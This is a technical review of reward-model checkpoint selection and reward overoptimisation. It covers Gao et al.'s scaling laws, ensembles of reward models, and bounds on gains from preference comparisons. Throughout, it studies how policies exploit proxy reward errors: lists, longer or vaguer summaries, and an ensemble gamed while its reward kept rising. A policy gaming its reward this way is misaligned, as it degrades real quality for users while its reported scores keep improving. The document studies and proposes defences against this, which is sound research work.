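The best-of-16 results fall steadily with the benchmark score, but the reinforcement learning results do not.

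Malik and colleagues trained three of their 17 reward models on reversed labels. In the published scores for the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and result is 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for reinforcement learning. Five of these 14 came from a different model family than the policy or had trained on different prompts, and they had some of the highest benchmark scores, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy does harm. The reversed-label models show that a very inaccurate reward model ruins a policy, so some accuracy is necessary.

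A benchmark can predict the results of reinforcement learning when it closely matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and tested the policies on questions about different cultures. Scores on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark, which covers cultural knowledge and values in ten languages, explained more than 60%.

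*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), another specialised benchmark, gave weaker results. It tests whether reward models can recognise answers that suit a particular user. Its rank correlation with policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, while two older benchmarks reached at most 0.14. With only six reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these figures neither support nor contradict the idea that benchmarks predict best-of-n results better than PPO results.

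Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that are language models and write out their judgements. They performed about equally on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily when each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. One of the resulting policies kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the other's results collapsed.

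### Choosing a checkpoint for each use

For best-of-n, a developer should choose the checkpoint that most accurately ranks text from the policy that will generate the candidates, regardless of how widely the checkpoint's scores are spread.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy on the policy's own responses is a better first filter than accuracy on a general benchmark. Among checkpoints that are about equally accurate, the one with higher reward variance is likely to train the policy faster. To measure the variance, the developer can sample 16 responses to each of 300 training prompts, score them with every checkpoint and put the scores on a common scale. Scoring takes little time with a small encoder. At the speed Hugging Face measured for DeBERTa on an RTX 3090, all 4,800 responses would take about 18 seconds per checkpoint. The developer can also use these samples to calculate the average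 scores needed for harm-aware accuracy.

The choice of checkpoint also depends on the planned length of training. A less accurate checkpoint with high variance may give the larger gain in a short run, but accuracy becomes more important in a longer run because the policy has more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

None of these measures is reliable enough to decide which checkpoint to use. If the decision matters, the developer should train the policy briefly against two or three of the best checkpoints, with several random seeds each, and have people or an independently trained judge compare the results. The reward model's own score is unsuitable for this comparison because it usually rises even when the policy gets worse.

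Such a trial is also worth running with an encoder reward model because it cannot come from the same family as a decoder policy, so it lacks the match that helped in Malik and colleagues' tests. PrefBERT improved Qwen policies, so a shared family is not essential, but no one seems to have measured how much an encoder loses without one.

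## OpenAI's gold reward experiments: how far a reward model can be optimised against

A policy's reward score can keep rising after its answers have started to get worse, so a developer needs some idea of when to stop. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where this turning point lies for reward models of many sizes and found that two short formulas describe how quality rises and then falls. All their reward models were decoders, but the smallest had 3 million parameters, far fewer than DeBERTa or ModernBERT.

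### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout an optimisation run would take a huge number of human judgements. Instead of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model and treated its score as the truth. They took pairs of answers that a policy had written to the same prompt and always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% to measure validation loss.

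The team used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It left out two even smaller models, which did little better than guessing. It then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded both the proxy and the gold score. To make the scores comparable, it shifted both so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

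The table follows one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as n increases. The proxy has 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer the proxy ranks highest | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
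| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranks the right answer first among ten samples, but among 30 it ranks a worse one first. The gold score varies erratically on a single question like this, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.

### The two laws and their peaks

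For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Gao and colleagues therefore used its square root as their measure of distance:

d = √KL

For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward follows

R = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive, are fitted to the data, and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later.

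The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero:

d = a/(2b), KL = a²/(4b²), R = a²/(4b)

The gold score peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b). With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2, that is d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gain there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. A chart caption in the original mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the highest gold score. A divergence of 6.25 nats corresponds to about 1,400 samples, using the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

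| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 samples give 79% of the largest possible gain and 64 give 92%. Going from 1,400 to 60,000 samples takes far more computation but lowers the gold reward by only 0.09. With a better proxy, reaching the peak takes an impractical number of samples. At b = 0.1 the peak would be at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion. Someone who picks the best of 16 or 64 answers will therefore usually be limited by computation before overoptimisation becomes serious, unless the reward model is very poor.

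For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when

log d = a/b − 1, so d = e^(a/b − 1) and R = b·d

The ratio a/b is now in an exponent, so the peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, the gain peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats if b = 0.5, and at 1.79 after 20 nats if b = 0.4.

The best-of-n law has stronger support than the reinforcement learning law. The team chose it from data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the test with 60,000 samples, and the results matched its prediction. The reinforcement learning law cannot be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero. The team kept it because the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient.

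A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), supports the general rise and fall in quality more than the exact formula. It examined methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward and three Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Quality again rose and then fell, and the law with the logarithm fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well.

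### The same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and more to overoptimise. Best-of-n only chooses among texts sampled from the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the policy can drift in ways that change its text without affecting the proxy or gold reward. A limit of 10 nats therefore restricts reinforcement learning much more than best-of-n.

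Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward any method could reach at a given divergence. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. But getting close at high divergence took almost 10,000 samples per question, which is impractical for a deployed system.

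When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but peaked at a higher gold reward.

Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve its gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. The team warns that this result may depend on its PPO settings, and it ran its other experiments without a penalty.

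The 6-billion-parameter policy did not exploit the proxy more than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy did. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. The coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so the team could predict the peak gold score for untested sizes. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy, and only *b* changed, falling as the proxies grew. By this measure, a small reward model is about as good a guide as a large one at the start of training but a worse one later.

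More comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed its gap to the proxy score. The coefficients changed less regularly with data size, and the team gave no formula for the relationship. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) aims to provide one.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to chance, and optimising against them gained little. Above that threshold all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not cross the threshold noticeably earlier, which the team says contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to the setup. The figure of 2,000 is therefore a warning sign for very small datasets, not a fixed threshold for every network. An encoder already trained on other preference data probably needs fewer new comparisons.

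The threshold might have reflected too few weight updates. To check, the team trained proxies for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many updates as one epoch on 8,000.

| Training data | Epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal scores for every answer) | – | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The three extra epochs barely changed the proxies' loss and did not change the gold score, while four times the data improved both substantially. This is consistent with the gain that Malik and colleagues got from a second epoch at low learning rates, because they had 270,000 pairs and their models had clearly learned something in the first epoch. A developer with only a couple of thousand comparisons will gain more from buying more labels than from further passes through the data.

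### Does equal validation loss mean equal robustness?

A large proxy trained on little data can have the same validation loss as a small one trained on more. Gao and colleagues suspected that two such models would be equally robust to optimisation. If so, a developer could compare reward models by validation loss alone. They plotted the gold score after best-of-1,000 selection against validation loss for many combinations of model size and amount of training data, and found what they call weak evidence for the idea.

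This result is the most relevant in their work to choosing a checkpoint, but it does not extend to small differences in loss. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models with 44 million parameters on identical data, changing only the random seed. The models' validation losses varied slightly, but this variation did not predict which models would overoptimise. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n selection, while some with lower losses did.

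The two findings are compatible. The OpenAI proxies ranged from near chance to fairly accurate, and most of the plotted points were averages over several seeds, which hides differences between individual runs. A developer can use validation loss to reject a clearly worse model size, dataset or learning rate, but it is little help in choosing between runs with nearly equal losses, which is the choice developers most often face.

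Rafailov and colleagues found something similar with DPO. A policy trained this way contains an implicit reward model, whose accuracy can be measured on preference pairs. Among policies of the same size, neither that accuracy nor the training loss was clearly related to the quality of the policy's answers.

### Why proxy and gold reward separate

One cause is that selection favours lucky errors. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold score is

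s × (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the average is 1.6. The highest-scoring answer out of many scores well partly because it is good and partly because the proxy overrates it.

This noise explains why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why gold reward falls, because the formula always gives a higher average gold reward for a higher proxy score. The fall must have another cause, or the noise must have a very different distribution.

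Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. A proxy learns from the kinds of answers in its training data, and optimisation produces other kinds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length. This would work for ordinary answers, but the policy would go on to write answers far longer than any the proxy trained on, where extra length makes them worse. They think noise reduces a, and distribution shift is mostly responsible for b. The fall in b with proxy size would then mean that larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar text.

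Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how quickly such errors can come to dominate. The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by e^(r/β), so an answer that the proxy overrates by 1 gets e^(1/β) times the weight it should. That factor is 7.4 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore makes moderate errors the main thing the policy learns, even when they occur in answers it rarely wrote at first.

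Fresh labels attack distribution shift directly. After some training, the developer has people compare the policy's new answers and trains a new reward model on the results. If a and b stay the same and training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, the reinforcement learning law gives

R = k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, one round gains 1.36 and two rounds gain 2.30. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. It must fail for large k, because the law does not hold at short distances.

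### Keeping several reward models

A developer who has trained five reward models in order to pick the best could instead keep all five and combine their scores. If the models overrate different answers, the other scores can offset each model's errors. Coste and colleagues tested this with a setup close to OpenAI's but built from public decoders. They used Pythia reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained on 46,000 prompts and, in half of the experiments, reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

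The five members of each ensemble had the same training data and settings. Only the random seed differed. The team compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean of the five scores;
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five;
- the uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus a penalty λ times the variance of the five.

Suppose five reward models score two answers as follows, and λ = 0.5.

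| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

One model badly overrates answer B. That is enough to give B the higher mean, but both of the more cautious rules choose A.

Choosing among up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% with the reversed labels. With those noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the cautious rules prevented it. Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains, which depend on where the score's zero lies. With noisy labels, the ensembles' choices beat those of single models on about 58% of prompts. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the figure was 72 to 74%.

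Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and its policy ended up clearly worse. Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, and both usually beat ensembles of three.

Ensembles suit small encoders because each extra model needs little computation. Five encoders with 0.4 billion parameters each need a quarter as much computation per token as one 8-billion-parameter decoder. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs even less, in which three scoring heads share one network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this version reached about the same gold reward as three separate networks.

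### Members that share pretraining share errors

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network have much in common. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times on human preference data. They built some ensembles from five fine-tuning runs of one pretrained network and others from five models that were each fine-tuned from a different pretrained network.

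The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat a summary from the initial policy, with the larger T5-XXL reward model as judge. The ensembles use the mean score.

| Parameters per model | One model | Five, same pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

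Separate pretraining more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble at every size. Five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each matched a single model with 3 billion, using slightly more parameters in total. But at the smallest size, five models with 220 million parameters each did worse than one with 770 million, so an ensemble does not always make up for the small size of its members.

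Shared errors also show up when the models score each other's choices. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the chosen summary was 2.21 higher than for a single sample. The increase was 1.96 when models with the same pretraining did the scoring, and 1.68 when models with separate pretraining did. Part of the 2.21 increase came from errors that the selecting model shared with the first group but not the second.

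The difference is much larger in reinforcement learning. The next table gives the judge's score for policies trained on helpfulness dialogues with the smallest reward models.

| KL coefficient | One model | Five, same pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, a single reward model, an ensemble with shared pretraining and an ensemble with separate pretraining give almost equal results. With the weakest penalty, the policy trained against the single model collapses, and the ensemble with shared pretraining does little better. The ensemble with separate pretraining preserves most of the quality, although the score has passed its peak in that case too.

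A formula from Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows why similar members add so little. If J models have errors of equal variance, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent models would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98, and the total stays below 2 however many are added. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly prove that, as the ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the trained policy approaches the one that the members' shared bias would produce.

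Reward models can also share errors that come from the preference data rather than from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found five undesirable behaviours that even separately pretrained ensembles rewarded. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

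The uncertainty penalty cannot catch such errors, because it depends only on disagreement between the ensemble's members. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data. Far from that data, they may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction, so their agreement looks like confidence. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share, so a developer needs an outside check, such as human ratings or tests with known answers.

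An ensemble of models from different companies can also be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models jointly judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

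### Do the laws hold for encoders?

The rise and fall of gold reward is well established for decoders. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with Pythia, along with the benefits of larger proxies and more data. The pattern was hard to see in best-of-n without label noise, which suggests that OpenAI's perfectly consistent labels made its proxies look more robust than reward models trained on human votes would be.

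Two other features of the synthetic labels would make overoptimisation look milder than it is in practice. A reward model trained on human labels can learn the labellers' mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only looks correct, but here the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that the experiment could not detect.

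The closest test with encoders is in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-base reward model as the proxy and used a DeBERTa-v3-large reward model as gold. The two models ranked 85.7% of pairs the same way. They trained the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty and averaged each result over five seeds.

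| Training method | Highest gain in gold reward | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO, one reward model | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 36 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 1.43 | 32 |

The proxy and gold rewards diverged during training, as they do with decoders. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a bonus to the reward that keeps the policy from neglecting high-scoring answers it rarely writes. The ensembles did worse than a single reward model, contrary to the earlier results. They served only as a baseline here, and a different penalty or more varied members might have helped, but averaging several DeBERTa models may not improve a policy.

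The experiment used one main proxy size, did not vary the amount of preference data and did not fit either law. The coefficients for encoders are therefore unknown, as is the number of comparisons an encoder needs to do better than chance. The Ettin suite would suit a full repetition because it has matched encoders and decoders.

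## The 2026 MIT experiments: how the number of comparisons limits the gain

A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs has to decide how hard to optimise against the reward model trained on them. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons allow more optimisation, but gave no formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. It gives an upper limit on the gain in gold reward, based on the number of comparisons, M, and the KL divergence allowed for the policy, K. This limit rises very slowly with M. Their experiments support this slow growth, but the formula is a poor guide to the exact K a developer should choose.

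### A model with independent rewards

The theory replaces texts with a numbered list of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The policy then uses the labels to pick a relevant response. A base policy picks one without the labels, so its average reward is μ.

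The gain is the informed policy's average reward minus μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, 2pM is 6,000 and log 6,001 is 8.70. The comparisons then cap the gain at √17.4 = 4.17σ, however large K is. Doubling them to 600,000 raises the cap only to 4.33σ.

### Why the KL budget limits the gain

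The first half of the proof uses a standard inequality from information theory. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy.

Let R be the reward of the chosen response, t any positive number, and f = t(R − μ). The base policy ignores the rewards, so R is normally distributed under it and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

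gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). For K = 2, each term is σ and the cap is 2σ.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) had already proved this limit for any reward whose tails are no fatter than a normal distribution's. A better training algorithm cannot exceed it, but the gain can be larger if the policy writes very high-scoring responses more often than it would under a normal distribution.

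### Why the comparisons limit the gain

A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt.

Now suppose the policy knew the exact rewards of these relevant responses. It would take the best one, or an unknown response if they were all below average. Call the resulting gain Z. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the relevant compared responses, because the best response contributes one of the terms. Averaging gives

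average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2)

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so t × (average Z) ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t gives the second cap. The cap also holds for noisy labels, because the argument already allows the policy to depend on the exact rewards.

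### How much of the cap a policy can reach

Real comparisons only show which of two responses is better, so a policy gains less than the cap. To show what is achievable, Aouad and colleagues take √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With M = 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. At p = 0.01, about eight of them are relevant to a prompt, and the best of eight is on average about 1.4σ above the mean, a third of the cap. The team proves that the gain from this method comes within a factor of √2 of the cap, but only as M and K become very large.

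Labellers could do better by choosing each comparison based on earlier results, as a sorting algorithm does. With exact labels, 300,000 comparisons would rank about 20,000 responses. About 200 of them would be relevant, and the best of these would average about 2.7σ. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work.

### Setting the budget from the data

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger K no longer raises the cap. With a much smaller K, the policy cannot make full use of the labels. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow in step with log(pM).

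For best-of-n, K is about log(n) − 1. Setting this equal to log(2pM) gives n ≈ 5.4pM, so the number of samples, n, should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. The table uses p = 0.01.

| Comparisons | K at which the two limits meet (nats) | Cap on the gain | Matching n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.11 | 2.87σ | 165 |
| 30,000 | 6.40 | 3.58σ | 1,630 |
| 300,000 | 8.70 | 4.17σ | 16,300 |
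| 600,000 | 9.39 | 4.33σ | 32,600 |

These values of n are not recommendations, because developers have no direct way to measure p and the table uses the upper limit. The limit for the all-pairs design contains log(p√(2M)) instead, which is 2.05 nats for 300,000 comparisons and corresponds to about 20 samples. The theory therefore leaves a range for n from about 20 to 16,300.

The model also does not reproduce the fall in gold reward that makes a budget necessary. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its average gold reward given the labels, which is the best possible use of them. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, so the gain only levels off.

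Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse a reward model with arbitrary errors, and there the fall does appear. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they show that best-of-n falls short of a good policy by at most

C/n + ε√n

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the policy's responses, and C is larger when the policy rarely writes good ones. Drawing more samples raises the chance that one is good, which shrinks the first term, but also the chance that the reward model badly overrates one, which increases the second. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3).

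If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, as errors do in many simple statistical models, the best n grows only with the cube root of M. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about 2.2 times as many samples. Both theories give limits rather than predictions, so neither determines how fast n should grow with M.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar choice among many outcomes, but measures the data in bits of information about the true reward. A set of M yes-or-no labels supplies at most M bits. The paper gives conditions under which a highly capable optimiser with too little information does worse than a policy chosen with no information about that reward, while an optimiser with limited capability does well.

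### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the growth with M in a setup like OpenAI's. A public 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 supplied the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and the team divided each set of 600 into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons.

The proxies were Qwen3 decoders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For many values of n, the team calculated the gold score of the response the proxy would select, averaged over all possible sets of n responses from the pool. This averaging removes most of the sampling noise. At n = 8,192 there is only one set, so each prompt contributes a single response.

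The team recorded each proxy's highest average gain and fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks at ten values of M. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
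| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For the last row, the team reweighted the responses in the pool by their proxy scores to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### How well the data support the formula

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. On the fitted curve, adding 600 comparisons to an initial 600 gives 13% of the improvement seen over the whole range, while adding 150,000 to an initial 150,000 gives only 10%.

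For the smallest proxy, the difference in fit between √(log M) and log M is far from statistically significant, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. With exact labels, √(log M) fits the two larger proxies significantly better than log M does. But the two functions have almost the same shape over this range, with a linear fit of one to the other giving an R² of about 0.998.

The √(log M) and log M curves differ more beyond 300,000 comparisons. If both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000, going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the improvement already seen under √(log M), and 74% under log M. A curve that eventually levels off, such as a − b·M^(−0.05), would also look nearly the same between 600 and 300,000.

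The fits test only the shape of the curve, because the team fitted both the intercept a and the slope b, while the theory has no free intercept and limits the slope. The team also fitted the height of each peak and not the n at which it occurred, so the fits do not test the advice about K.

The numbers of prompts and weight updates also grew with the number of comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxies received between one and 500 updates. Gao and colleagues separated the effect of more data from that of longer training by repeating a small dataset, but here every proxy trained for a single pass. The ten proxies on each curve also appear to be checkpoints from one run, so another random seed might shift the whole curve.

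The team chose the best n on the same 128 prompts it used to measure the gain. This overstates the peaks, as choosing a checkpoint by its test score would, but probably only a little, because the averaging makes the curves smooth. However, a developer without gold scores would not know where to stop increasing n.

The noisy experiments chose labels at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them, and growth was still slow. Noise had a stronger effect in a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025). There, 25% label noise, about the level of human disagreement, made best-of-n worse beyond 16 samples. The difference may arise partly because Bradley-Terry noise mostly reverses the labels of close pairs, where a mistake does little harm.

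None of the labels came from people. People share biases, which do not average out as random errors do. Counting comparisons also treats them all as equally useful, but Liu and colleagues found that adding uncurated pairs helps little.

The team did not train a policy either. Both methods chose among responses the original model had already written, so neither could produce the unfamiliar text that reinforcement learning does. Razin and colleagues showed that the best reward model for selecting responses can be a poor one for training, so the curve may look different for a trained policy.

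### Networks generalise, but the model's labels do not

In the theory, a comparison gives no information about any response outside the pair. The test responses in the experiment were answers to prompts that were not in the training data, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain.

Each response also appeared in only one training pair. With exact labels and independent rewards, the winner of such a pair is on average 0.56σ above the mean. More pairs don't help distinguish one winner from another, so the gain would stay at or below 0.56σ however large M became.

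The growth in the experiment must therefore come from the network applying patterns it learned from some texts to others. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for this ability. But shared patterns can also invalidate the upper limit. If the gold reward depended only on length, a reward model could learn from a single comparison that longer responses are better, and then rank any number of new ones. The formula matches the shape of the experimental curve, but the proof does not explain why a network should follow it.

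Pretraining affects which patterns a network can learn from a given set of pairs. The experiment used only decoders from one family, so its values of a and b do not apply to encoders such as DeBERTa or ModernBERT.

### Measuring the best n directly

A developer who can get trusted scores for a sample of responses does not need to infer n from M. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calibrate n once on responses that have both a proxy score and a trusted score, for instance from a model too expensive to run on every answer. They convert the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. The average true reward then stops rising where

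average over u of [true reward × (1 + n·log u) × u^(n−1)] = 0

They tested this on proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with and without 25% label noise. The method located the peak when the true reward rose and then fell. Some proxies conflicted with the true reward throughout, and for those the best choice was not to optimise at all.

They also tuned a softer version of best-of-n, which picks high-scoring responses more often but does not always take the top one. In a simulation where the proxy's scores were wrong only for its top 5% of responses, the softer version raised the average true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples.

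The true reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one. Suppose most responses are good, but those in the proxy's top 1% are bad, those in its top 0.01% are good and those in its top 0.0001% are bad. The average quality then falls, rises and falls again as n increases. A developer should therefore check the whole range of n that the system might use, rather than stop at the first peak.
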